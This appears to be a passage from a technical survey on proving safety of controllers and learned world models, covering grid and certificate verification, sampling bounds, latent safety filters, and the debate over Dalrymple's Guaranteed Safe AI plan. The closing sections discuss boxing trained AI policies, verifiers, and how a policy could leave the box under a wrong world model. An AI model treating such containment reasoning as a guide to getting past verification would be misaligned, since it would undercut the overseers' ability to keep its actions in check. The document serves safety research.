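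Suppose K is 10, the decrease is 0.1 everywhere, and each variable ranges from −1 to 1. Then τ can be at most 0.01, and each axis needs 100n cells. Two variables need 40,000 cells, four need 26 billion and six need about 5 × 10¹⁶. Using smaller cells only where necessary lowers these counts but doesn't change how they grow with the number of variables. For each cell, the verifier also has to average over the noise, dividing the noise into cells as well.

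Higher required probabilities make V steeper. If the starting and unsafe sets are one unit apart and the required probability ρ is 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 to a million over that distance. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to 13.8, and they compute tighter bounds on the steepness of the networks. Their method verified reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Using the logarithm removes most of the difficulty added by a stricter probability requirement, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of adding a variable.

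*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the training for continuous-time systems. The loss function adds up the worst possible violation on every cell, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. Training splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells to limit their number. It can also train the controller together with the certificate, so a failed proof guides changes to the controller. Kong and colleagues report that the method scales to five variables, which they present as an advance on the state of the art. They say that partitioning kept earlier neural supermartingales mostly low-dimensional.

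Other verifiers check the conditions with an SMT solver, which handles logical formulas with arithmetic. These also slow down as the dimension rises, according to Kong and colleagues. The adversary argument behind the lower bounds also explains why no checker that only evaluates B at points can do well on every system. The difficulty of checking matters for AI safety arguments that use certificates, because a certificate helps most when checking it takes much less computation than finding it.

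### Certificates checked on samples

Beyond five variables, Kong and colleagues drop the partition and test the conditions at random states. They fix all but the last layer of the network, so training becomes a linear program with one set of constraints per sample. This method scaled to at least ten variables. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar method, in which Rickard and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with statistical guarantees from the training samples.

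The number of samples doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space. With 100 adjustable weights, about 230,000 random states are enough to conclude, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the conditions fail on at most 0.1% of the sampled space. But the theorem behind the certificate no longer applies as it stands, because it requires the conditions to hold everywhere the system can go. Kong and colleagues state that they guarantee nothing in the region where the conditions fail.

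In many dimensions that region can contain every state the system usually visits. For the sixteen independent speeds discussed earlier, a certificate could be wrong on all of those states and still hold on 99.9999% of uniformly drawn ones. Drawing the samples from actual runs of the system would make the leftover region unlikely to be visited, but those runs already show how often the system fails.

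### Counting failures in simulated runs

Each simulated run of a fixed policy either fails or doesn't, so N independent runs are like N tosses of a biased coin. *Hoeffding's inequality* bounds the chance that the observed failure rate differs from the true probability by ε or more:

chance of such an error ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

For ε = 0.01 and a chance of one in a million, N is about 72,500. N does not depend on the number of state variables, which affects only the time per run. For systems like the ring of rooms, that time usually grows in proportion to the number of variables. Running 72,500 simulations of the 1,000-room building, each 100 steps long, takes about seven billion room updates, which an ordinary processor can finish in minutes.

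Small failure probabilities need a different calculation, since an error of 0.01 is useless when the target is one in a million. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 10⁻⁶, this chance drops to 5% at about 3 million runs, so that many runs without a failure support the claim that p is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

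These guarantees hold only if the policy is fixed before the runs begin. If the designer repairs it after seeing a failure, the old runs don't give a reliable estimate for the new policy, which needs a new set of runs. When many fixed policies are compared, the number of runs per policy grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. Estimating a million of them to within 0.01, with the same overall confidence, takes about 142,000 runs for each policy, compared with 72,500 for a single policy.

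The starting states must come from a fixed distribution too. Suppose one starting position in ten million always leads to a crash. The simulation runs will almost surely miss it, and the estimated failure probability will still be correct because that start is rare. But the claim that the vehicle is safe from every starting position would be false. Barrier functions and grids both cover every state in the starting set.

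Simulation also requires a probability for every choice in the model. If a pedestrian may step out at any moment, the failure probability is undefined until someone specifies how likely each moment is, and the result then holds only for those probabilities. Simulating against the worst pedestrian means finding the worst sequence of choices, and the lower bounds for finding best policies apply to that search. For the same reason, simulation can't replace the guarantee that covers every policy.

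The confidence level reflects the risk that the sampled runs are unrepresentative. A sound bound from a grid or a fully checked barrier function is certain given the model, whereas the result from 72,500 runs may be misleading once in a million experiments. For most purposes this difference is negligible compared with doubts about the model itself.

### Contraction and set erosion

In some systems the effects of disturbances fade, so a proof can follow a single path instead of covering the state space. Suppose a system with 100 interacting variables follows next x = Ax + w. Multiplying by A shrinks every vector to at most 70% of its length, and w adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each variable. A system that shrinks the distance between any two states in this way is *contracting*.

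The gap e between a noisy run and a noise-free run from the same start follows next e = Ae + w, so the effect of old noise shrinks as new noise is added. In any direction, the variance of the gap stays below 0.01 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 0.0196, which is a standard deviation of 0.14. Suppose every variable must stay between −1 and 1 for 30 steps, from any start within a distance of 0.3 from zero. The noise-free run never moves further out than 0.3, so each variable has a margin of at least 0.7, or five standard deviations. The chance of exceeding that margin is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per variable and step. Summed over 100 variables and 30 steps, the chance that any variable leaves the range is less than 0.001.

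The method is called *set erosion* because the verifier shrinks the safe set by the size of the likely gap and then only has to show that the noise-free system stays inside what remains. Order reduction narrowed the temperature band for a similar reason. With set erosion, the verifier must bound how strongly A shrinks vectors and follow noise-free paths. Both are feasible for linear systems with thousands of variables.

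The same comparison works for nonlinear contracting systems, but less precisely. If f shrinks distances to at most 70%, the mean squared gap stays below 0.0196 × n, since the noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the present gap. The typical gap is therefore at most about 0.14√n, which is 1.4 for 100 variables. This is a distance in the whole space, and without further structure all of it could fall on one variable. A ball of radius 1.4 doesn't fit in a box from −1 to 1, so the erosion would leave nothing. The bound grows much more slowly than an exponential, but the comparison still fails for large n unless the safe set has more room as n rises.

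Contraction is also a strong assumption. If distances could grow by 10% at each step, the gap after 30 steps could have a standard deviation 38 times that of the noise, compared with 1.4 times in the contracting case. Any system that has to make a decision expands distances somewhere. For example, two vehicles that approach an obstacle almost side by side may pass it on opposite sides. A network that predicts the next state is contracting only if its Lipschitz constant is below 1, and Badings and colleagues point out that computing this constant exactly is intractable. An upper bound above 1 doesn't settle whether the network is contracting. The method is therefore a natural fit for the heated rooms but not for city traffic.

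### Rare failures and driving

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a *curse of rarity* alongside the curse of dimensionality. Serious failures of a good driving system are so rare that almost all of the data contain no information about them. This hurts training as well as testing, because the noise in estimates of how to improve a driving policy grows exponentially with the rarity of the dangerous events. The paper gives examples of the rates a proof would have to reach, including a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for automated vehicles, which half the respondents in a survey would accept, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. By the calculation above, the first requires about 6 million runs without a failure, if the rate applies per run, and the second requires 3 billion failure-free flight hours, or more than 300,000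 years of simulated flying.

*Importance sampling* makes the rare event common in the simulator and corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a crash needs a gust of more than five standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating this probability to within about 10% takes about 350 million ordinary runs. If the simulator instead draws gusts from a bell curve centred on five standard deviations, and weights each run by the gust's probability density under the original curve divided by its density under the new one, about 570 runs are enough.

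The weights still make the method sensitive to dimension. Shifting a gust irrelevant to the crash by one standard deviation multiplies the mean square of the weights by e, or about 2.7. With 30 such gusts the factor is about 10¹³, and the estimate is useless. The method therefore works in high dimensions only if someone knows which few disturbances cause the failure.

*Importance splitting* defines a series of levels between normal operation and failure, such as shrinking distances between two cars, and starts new runs from the states in which earlier runs reached each level. It leaves the system's probabilities unchanged. If a failure of probability 10⁻⁶ is reached through six levels, each with probability 0.1 from the one before, then 10,000 runs per level estimate it to within about 7% in the ideal case. That takes 60,000 short runs, compared with about 185 million ordinary runs for the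 same accuracy. The specialised simulation of the lane change in the ARCH competition uses a method of this kind. Abate and colleagues report that another tool, hpnmg, now derives the measure of closeness to failure automatically.

But neither method can find a kind of failure that its designer didn't steer towards. If the levels measure the distance to the car in front, a child running in from the side doesn't change them. The estimate may then vary little between repeated experiments and still be far too low. Three million ordinary runs without a failure give a weaker bound, but it covers every kind of failure the simulator can produce.

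He and colleagues argue for direct statistical proof over proofs through intermediate models such as barrier functions and invariant sets. In their view, such models require explicit assumptions about the environment and often give bounds too pessimistic to use. They would instead represent the environment by a probability distribution over whole scenarios, perhaps one learned by a generative model. This avoids the conservatism of certificates, but the distribution must then match the real world. If a dangerous scenario accounts for most of the failures and is ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the true crash rate is almost ten times the proven one. Checking that the simulator gets this frequency right requires data on the rare event itself.

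## The size of learned world models and the safety analyses run on them

How much work a grid, a certificate or a reduced model takes depends mostly on the number of state variables. An engineer can count these in the equations for a building or a drone, but the count is less obvious for a learned world model, and developers usually advertise a different number.

### Four measures of size

The *parameter count* is the number of weights that training adjusts. A larger network takes longer to make a prediction, and its outputs are harder to bound over a cell, but the number of cells stays the same. The neural network in the cartpole benchmark has about 68,000 parameters and only four state variables, but its average guarantee was still just 0.004.

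The *latent state size* is how many values the latent state contains, which is n for a grid on the latent space.

The number of distinct latent states is finite only if all of those values are discrete. Backward recursion then needs one entry for each state.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a system is the number of independent directions in which the states it actually reaches can vary. A camera on the front of a train may record a million pixels, but if nothing else in the scene moves, the images depend only on the train's position along the track. They form a curve in the space of all images, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

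Latent states are large even in compact world models. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tests three of them. LeWM has a latent state of 192 numbers, TD-MPC2 has 512, and the tested version of DreamerV3 has 1,536. The factored grids in the benchmark experiments stopped at seven variables.

### The discrete part of DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on futures the model predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes six versions with 12 million to 400 million parameters. In each, the state has two parts. The recurrent state h is a vector of continuous numbers that the network updates from the previous state and action. The other part, z, is a list of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of classes.

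In the version with 50 million parameters, z consists of 32 variables with 32 classes each. Each variable carries 5 bits, so z has 160 bits and 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The default version has 200 million parameters and 64 classes per variable, which gives 2¹⁹² possible values. A grid with eight cells per axis uses three bits per state variable, so 160 bits correspond to about 53 state variables. The finite models that Delgrange and colleagues learned had 9 to 14 bits.

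The Minecraft agent trains on 100 million steps of the game, so it encounters at most 100 million of its 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations there. An analyst can't easily keep only the likely ones, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of uniform noise into every categorical distribution to prevent spikes in the training loss. Even when the network is certain about all 32 variables, at least one of them takes a class other than the predicted one in about 27% of steps. If the analyst kept only the most likely combination at each step, about 4% of runs would still be inside the reduced model after ten steps. Removing the noise first would solve this, but the analysis would then cover a slightly different model from the one that trained the policy.

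The noise also sets a minimum failure probability. Suppose a crash occurs in the model whenever one particular variable takes one particular class. The noise alone makes this happen with probability 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, at every step, and about 0.9% over 30 steps. No proof about this model could show that the crash is rarer than that, even if the real system never crashes.

### Independent draws and the recurrent state

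The current state and action determine the next h, and given that h, the model draws the 32 categorical variables of z independently. The next state therefore has a product distribution, and factored grids need this independence. Describing the distribution of z from one exact state takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 probabilities instead of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

This makes each row of the transition table short, but the table still needs a row for every starting cell, and the starting cells must cover h as well as z. In the smaller implementation, h has 512 numbers. With only two cells per number, a row of interval bounds takes about 33 KB, and the table has 2⁵¹² × 2¹⁶⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10²⁰². In the version with 50 million parameters, h has 4,096 numbers, which raises the count to about 10¹²⁸¹.

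The bounds in those rows would also be useless. The update of h contains no noise, so most transitions get the interval from 0 to 1, as they did for the position of the vehicle approaching the loading bay. The probabilities for z then depend on h through a neural network, and they can vary widely across a cell that covers half the range of every recurrent number.

Every value in the network's next recurrent state can depend on every value in the current one, so recording which variables influence which does not help. The recurrent weights connect each of the network's eight blocks only to itself, which makes the blocks look like natural parts for a compositional proof. But Hafner and colleagues also feed the network an embedding of the whole recurrent state at every step, specifically to let the blocks mix.

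An analyst could avoid gridding h by starting from one fixed state. The earlier draws of z and the actions then determine h exactly, so a list of histories can replace the grid. Under a fixed policy there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ histories after one step and 2²⁴⁰⁰ after 15 steps, the length of DreamerV3's imagined rollouts during training.

### Video world models

The successor, Dreamer 4, has no discrete part. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it with 2 billion parameters, 400 million in a *tokenizer* that compresses video frames and 1.6 billion in the network that predicts the next compressed frame. Each compressed frame has 512 × 16 = 8,192 continuous numbers. The prediction depends on up to 192 past frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. The state, meaning everything that helps to predict the future, therefore has about 1.6 million numbers.

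Dreamer 4 also lacks the independence that DreamerV3 has. It starts each new frame from independent normal noise, with one noise value for each value in the frame, and turns it into the frame in four passes through the network. Each pass mixes the values, so errors in different parts of the frame can be correlated, and a factored interval model would therefore be unsound.

Discrete video models have the same problem as DreamerV3, on a larger scale. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts frames of 320 tokens, each with 7 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 4,375 possible values, which gives about 2³⁸⁷⁰ possible frames. Like DreamerV3, the predictor also keeps recurrent features, so the tokens are only part of its state.

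| Model | Parameters | State | Discrete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, 50M version | 50 million | 32 variables with 32 classes, plus 4,096 numbers | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| DreamerV3, default | 200 million | 32 variables with 64 classes, plus 8,192 numbers | 2¹⁹² |
| Dreamer 4 | 2 billion | 8,192 numbers per frame, up to 192 frames | none |
| Inertial video world model | 120 million in the tokenizer alone | 320 tokens per frame, plus recurrent features | 2³⁸⁷⁰ per frame |

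The largest models have fewer published details. NVIDIA (2026) released its Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation in November, and each of the four has 16 billion parameters, according to O’Shei’s (2026) *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds that details can drift in longer simulations, but gives no parameter count or latent size. A guarantee for an hour of operation would mean little in a model that keeps a scene consistent for only a few minutes.

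Parameter counts for plain video generators are easy to find but matter less here, because these models respond to a text prompt, not a stream of actions, so there is no policy to verify in them. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives 30 billion parameters for Meta's Movie Gen, and *YoCausal* (2026) tests 13 open text-to-video models whose names list sizes from 1.3 to 14 billion.

Simulation is still practical for models of this size. Dreamer 4 produces 21 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 processor, roughly the speed of the game. The 72,500 runs that estimate a failure probability to within 0.01 would take about eight days on one processor if each run lasted ten seconds. Three million such runs would take about eight hours on a thousand processors. If each of the 72,500 runs lasted an hour, they would take about three days on a thousand processors, but the model retains nothing that leaves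 its 9.6-second window.

The estimate would apply to Minecraft as the model simulates it, not to the real game. A human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Hafner and colleagues nevertheless call the model "far from a full clone of the game", mainly because it has a short memory and tracks the player's inventory unreliably. A model that learns mostly from successes predicts success too often, which matters for any safety estimate, so they trained the predictions only on recordings drawn uniformly and trained the policy on recordings that accomplish a task.

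### What an intrinsic dimension would prove

The latent sizes overstate the difficulty if the states that occur lie on a surface of much lower dimension. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a world model on images of a simulated car. The car's two coordinates and its heading determine the image, but the latent state has 544 numbers. If the encoder looked only at the current image, all its outputs would lie on a three-dimensional surface, and three dimensions are easy to grid. The recurrent part also depends on the past and on random draws, which can add dimensions.

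When a system's true state is unknown, its dimension can be estimated by counting the neighbours of each recorded state. Doubling the distance from a state multiplies the number of recorded states within that distance by 2 on a curve, 4 on a flat surface and 2ᵈ in d dimensions. If a typical state has 50 neighbours within distance 1 and 400 within distance 2, d is about 3.

Such estimates tend to be too low when data are limited. A million recorded states form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. In d dimensions, roughly one pair in 10ᵈ is closer together than a tenth of the width of the whole set, so with 12 dimensions there would probably be no such pair. A million states are therefore too few to detect more than about 11 dimensions at that resolution.

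Hafner and colleagues report the latent size of Dreamer 4 but not its intrinsic dimension. The machine being modelled sometimes gives a lower limit on that dimension. One of the Cosmos 3 models predicts video from the control signals of a two-armed robot with 59 joint values. If these can all vary independently, the robot's positions alone have 59 dimensions, however well the model compresses its images. A grid with eight cells per axis would have about 2 × 10⁵³ cells, without counting speeds or any object the robot touches.

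A low estimate of the dimension would justify looking for a smaller model and would indicate roughly how large a grid on that model would be. It would not by itself support any bound on the probability of failure, because it describes only the states that one policy visited, and another policy may leave the surface those states lie near. A rare hazard, such as worn brakes in one state out of a thousand, can also add a direction that hardly affects the neighbour counts. The analyst would still need coordinates on the surface and, as with any compressed model, a worst-case error bound.

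In practice, learned dynamics do stray from the data they were trained on. To limit this drift in the latent state when training on imagined futures, Nakamura and colleagues started each one from the encoding of a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps.

### A generator in place of the camera

Verification of camera-based controllers avoids these problems by starting from a small state that people choose. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, and nobody can write down which of the possible images a camera will produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real-world images mathematically.

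Katz and colleagues, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), replaced the camera with a generative model that produces an image from a low-dimensional aircraft state and a few latent variables for other variation in the scene. Connected to the controller, it forms a single network that maps these inputs to a steering command. A verifier can then grid the inputs, as for any small system.

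If the state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading, and two latent numbers describe everything else, a grid with fifty cells per axis has 6.25 million cells, which is manageable. The latent numbers don't need dynamics, because the verifier can allow them to take any value at every step.

Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To judge how much that leaves out, they compared two generators using a recall metric, which measures how well a generator covers the real images. The metric is an empirical measurement, so the overall argument depends on a statistical premise, and that premise has to be very strong. If one real frame in a hundred looked unlike anything the generator produces, and these frames came up independently,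 a run of 100 frames would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

The 2024 paper still describes this approach, in which a generator draws images from the state alone, as the state of the art. One of the Cosmos 3 models works similarly. O'Shei explains that a conventional physics simulator computes the contacts and depths, and the neural network only turns them into camera images. The simulator's state is explicit, and O'Shei considers this split far more reliable for validating robot controllers than a network that has to learn physics from video. A proof would still need to bound the output of a 16-billion-parameter network over every cell, so the parameter count does matter here. The method also needs a task with a small state, such as taxiing along an empty runway, which rules out a kitchen full of objects.

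### Safety filters in the latent space

Nakamura and colleagues work without a hand-written state, and aim at failures that are hard to define in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. They first train a world model on recordings of a robot. People label which observations show a failure, and a small classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) from the labels, which is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. The last step is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory that finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. In its latent form it computes

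V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(next z)] },

where the maximum is over the robot's actions. If the current margin is 0.3 but the three available actions lead to values of −0.2, −0.1 and −0.05, then V is −0.05. Nothing has spilled yet, but no available action can prevent it.

A *safety filter* uses V to supervise another policy. At every step it predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and allows the action if V stays above a threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest V. The filter doesn't depend on the policy, so the same one can supervise a neural network or a person with a joystick.

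V is not a probability. Suppose an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and to −1, a certain failure, with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 0.8, so the filter would allow it under the threshold of 0.4 used in the simulated experiments. Nakamura and colleagues mention that using the worst case over several samples instead of the average could make the filter more cautious.

They call an exact solution intractable for their latent of 544 numbers, so they approximate V by reinforcement learning, with a discount factor that makes the recursion converge. In the car example, they could compare the result with an exact solution on a three-dimensional grid. The filter misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe, or about 1.4% of the unsafe states. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller avoids the obstacle, the latent safety policy avoided it 240 times. A policy trained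 the same way on the car's true state avoided it 246 times, so most of the latent policy's six additional failures came from the learned world model.

In a second version of the experiment, the training data contained no right turns, so the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious, but a gap that left out a hazard would make it not cautious enough. Nakamura and colleagues list as a limitation that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

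The other experiments had no exact solution to compare with. In a simulation, a robot had to lift a block without knocking over two others, and a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. On the real arm, the latent state had 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers. The last column gives 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the failure rate with the filter.

| Task | Runs | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Interval |
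|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simulated | 50 | 18 | 10 | 10–34% |
| Bag, weak policy | 15 | 11 | 4 | 8–55% |
| Bag, strong policy | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.2–32% |

The filter clearly helped the weak policy, and three of that policy's four remaining failures spilled a single sweet. It also didn't hinder the strong policy. But these success rates come from a few dozen runs, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 30%. They also apply only to similar bags. The filter handled bags of a different colour but failed on another brand in stiffer packaging. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bag as similar to the old one, while the learned dynamics were those of the old bag.

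They say the method "currently lacks formal assurances", because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. The learned V could serve as a candidate certificate, but proving it would require checking it over 544 variables, and the partition-based checks of Kong and colleagues handled at most five.

### Newer filters and a statistical bound

Later work has mostly tried to fix particular weaknesses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses the problem that a world model, when it lacks data, can predict futures that would never happen, and that the filter relies on these predictions both in training and in use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also deals with safety analysis under wrong predictions. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses the need to compute a separate value function for each safety requirement.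 Its filter takes an image of what to avoid as an extra input, so a user can change the requirement while the robot is running. The extra input makes the filter more practical, but it also enlarges the space that any proof would have to cover.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) comes closest to a guarantee. It starts from the fact that a filter can distinguish only the states that the encoder distinguishes. Suppose 100 recorded situations share practically the same latent state, and the proposed action leads to a spill in three of them. A filter that may let through at most 1% of failures has to block the action in all 100, including the 97 where it would have been harmless. This overlap is a property of the latent representation, so a better value function cannot remove it.

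The paper measures the overlap from labelled transitions and derives a *conformal* bound, a statistical guarantee based on held-out data. For example, if the filter ranks 99 known failures from most to least dangerous and blocks everything it rates at least as dangerous as the 95th, it also blocks a new failure with probability at least 95%. The guarantee holds for any number of latent variables, but it requires the new failure to come from the same distribution as the 99, and a new policy or a stiffer bag changes that distribution.

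The paper compares three designs that use the safety labels differently. In the first, a filter reads the latent of an unchanged world model, as on the real robot arm. In the second, the labels help train the world model, so that its latent retains what matters for safety. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone and runs beside the world model. All three depend on someone having labelled the relevant failures, and the paper warns that a certificate on the latent does not automatically certify the true system.

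### Prediction and assurance

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, published in June, Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, argues that size is not the main obstacle to *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe in its intended setting. World models are good at predicting what is likely to happen, but assurance also needs operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty, causal relationships and a definition of acceptable behaviour, and these are often outside the model.

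Zou's example is a self-driving car in fog. A model trained on recordings may learn that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. An engineer needs to know how the risk changes if visibility drops while everything else stays the same, and whether the car can detect that it has left the conditions in which engineers validated it. If drivers in the recordings slowed down in fog, the correlation understates the danger for a car that doesn't.

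The post contains no measurements, and its argument applies less to some models than to others. Dreamer 4 learns how the player's actions affect the future, and Hafner and colleagues found that this carried over to parts of the game where the training data had video but no recorded actions. That is a form of causal knowledge, although it concerns the agent's actions and not changes in the weather or the sensors. The failure with the stiffer bag supports Zou's point, because the filter gave no sign that the bag was outside the conditions it had learned.

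## The dispute over verifying general AI against a world model

Zou objected that a world model leaves out the operating assumptions and the definition of acceptable behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes making powerful AI safe by having people write these down in mathematics too, and then requiring a proof. The group of 17 includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Alessandro Abate, who helped develop several of the grid and order-reduction methods described earlier.

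### Three components

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Other people must be able to audit this certificate, so they don't have to trust the AI system or its developer.

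The loading-bay problem already has a world model (the equations for position and speed), a specification ("park within 30 seconds without hitting the wall, with probability at least 0.95") and a verifier (robust value iteration). An auditor can check the verifier's output by repeating the calculation. A barrier function gives the auditor less to read, since the certificate is then one function and a proof that it meets four conditions.

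*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, describes it as a family of approaches that share this architecture. An argument against grids therefore applies to only some of them. The lower bounds of Chow and Tsitsiklis apply more broadly, to any deterministic verifier that can only look up values of the model and must work for a very wide class of systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the main technical challenges for each part of their approach and suggest possible solutions, so they are offering a research programme and not a finished method. They also argue that the approach is necessary because the main alternatives are inadequate, but even if true, this is no evidence that the approach will work. One commenter on the forum post announcing the paper wrote that it was not a technical agenda at all. The commenter saw its main contribution as three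 scales for rating how reliable a safety argument is, along with a view of how high developers should aim and how low current systems score.

### Dalrymple's own version

David Dalrymple had already been promoting a specific plan of this kind, first as Open Agency Architecture and later as Safeguarded AI, which is also the name of the British programme that funds the Petri-net project. *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments Dalrymple wrote as davidad, describes how the plan would work. AI modules first help people build a human-understandable world model. The developers then discard the modules and train a new policy only in simulations within that model. A verifier checks the policy against the specification. The policy then runs for a few days before human operators decide whether to deploy it again.

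The world model in this plan allows a set of probability distributions at each step, and the guarantee must hold for the worst of them, as it must against the adversary in an interval Markov decision process. Dalrymple wants the sets to be especially wide for human decisions, so that the AI gains nothing from predicting people closely and steering them.

Wide sets can make the worst-case probability of harm much higher than the true probability. Suppose an accident happens whenever a person makes a certain mistake, and the model specifies only that the chance of this is between 0 and 0.1% in any hour. Over a five-day deployment, the worst-case probability of an accident is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. If people really make the mistake once in 100,000 hours, the true probability is about 0.12%. If the model puts no limits on human behaviour, the worst case includes every harm that people can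 cause by themselves. The specification has to exclude those harms, or no policy can meet it.

### The exchange of 2023

In 2023, Dalrymple published a list of well-known AI alignment problems and explained how the plan would solve each. One is that a system can behave well in every test but badly in a new situation. Dalrymple answered that only a statement about all situations can rule this out, and that stochastic model checking can prove such statements in the form of probability bounds.

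Daniel Murfet replied in the comments that this was not feasible "even in principle" because the world model would have too many states and actions for tools like COOL-MC. As Murfet understood it, COOL-MC first builds a Markov chain by querying the neural network and then checks the chain. Murfet guessed that Dalrymple had in mind a learned coarse-graining, a grouping of states and actions into larger units. The verifier would then have to either run the full procedure until it reached its resource limit, missing some states, or check the coarse model and depend on how good the grouping was.

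Dalrymple agreed that verifying real systems requires coarse-graining, that the groupings would be mostly or entirely learned, and that computing time trades off against the tightness of the bound. The disagreement was about soundness. Dalrymple held that a verifier can get guaranteed bounds in finite time for a model with uncountably many states, and pointed Murfet to interval MDP abstraction.

Dalrymple is right on this narrow point. Interval abstraction misses no states, because every state belongs to a cell, and imprecision within a cell widens the bound. Even a grid with a single cell soundly shows that the probability lies between 0 and 1. A learned grouping can also be sound if someone proves valid intervals for every group. The learned models of Delgrange and colleagues don't meet this condition, because their error bounds are averages over visited states. Murfet's worry about the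 quality of the grouping therefore applies to existing learned abstractions.

"In finite time" is also a weak guarantee. With 100 state variables and only two cells per axis, one pass over the cells takes about 40,000 years on a machine that handles 10¹⁸ cells per second. That assumes a single operation per cell, and two cells per axis would rarely give a useful bound. But this calculation doesn't establish Murfet's "in principle" claim, because it rules out only methods that visit every cell. The theorems that cover all algorithms concern the hardest systems in a class, and nobody has shown that a world model written by people, with its structure explicit, must be among them.

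Dalrymple didn't rely on grids or expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. In the same reply, Dalrymple wrote that powerful AI heuristics would have to help find the proofs, using many types of argument besides a single coarse-graining. This would depend on a good framework for building world models out of components, which Dalrymple called the hard part and the first thing to work on. Murfet, who had already suggested that such a framework might be the hard part, replied that Dalrymple's answer made a lot of sense.

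### Loose bounds and wrong models

Dalrymple added that if the bound is too loose, the policy stays in the box, the isolated computer on which the developers trained it. The project then fails without causing a disaster, which is an advantage over methods whose errors let dangerous systems through. Dalrymple accepts the risk of this failure. In one comment, he named paralysis, where the AI system does nothing, as the most likely way for the whole plan to fail. In another, he put the chance that the plan works in time at only about 30%.

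A verifier protects people only as long as they obey it. In the office-building experiment of Haesaert and colleagues, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.684, while the simulated building succeeded in 99.9% of runs. A rule requiring a proven probability of 0.95 would keep that controller switched off, and its owner would have good reason to think the rule absurd. The temptation to ignore the rule would be much greater with a valuable AI system, and a competitor without such a rule could deploy first. Dalrymple's plan therefore also calls for limits on computing power almost everywhere in the world, enforced by monitoring. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan, doubted that society would accept these limits even if the technical parts worked.

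Joe Collman, who debated the plan with Dalrymple, discusses a threshold of less than one catastrophic event per millennium. For policies that run for a week at a time, this means a failure probability of about 0.00002 per run. In experiments by Mathiesen and colleagues, the best guarantee for six variables allowed an average failure probability of 0.042 over ten steps, about 2,000 times larger. Collman's own objection was that a specification can't list everything people care about, and most of the ways to avoid the listed catastrophes might still be very undesirable. A specification that covers only a limited time also guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards.

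Failure is harmless only when the bound is loose. If the model is wrong about the world, as with the worn brakes, the policy can leave the box even if the bound is tight.

### How much a world model must know

Much of the criticism of the 2024 paper concerned the world model itself. A sceptic commenting on the post by Dalrymple and colleagues thought that hand-building an interpretable model that predicts the world well enough was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The sceptic gave the example of an AI system that runs code. For the system to do this safely, the model has to distinguish harmless code from code that exploits a *zero-day*, a security flaw that the people responsible for the software don't yet know about. The sceptic thought this probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

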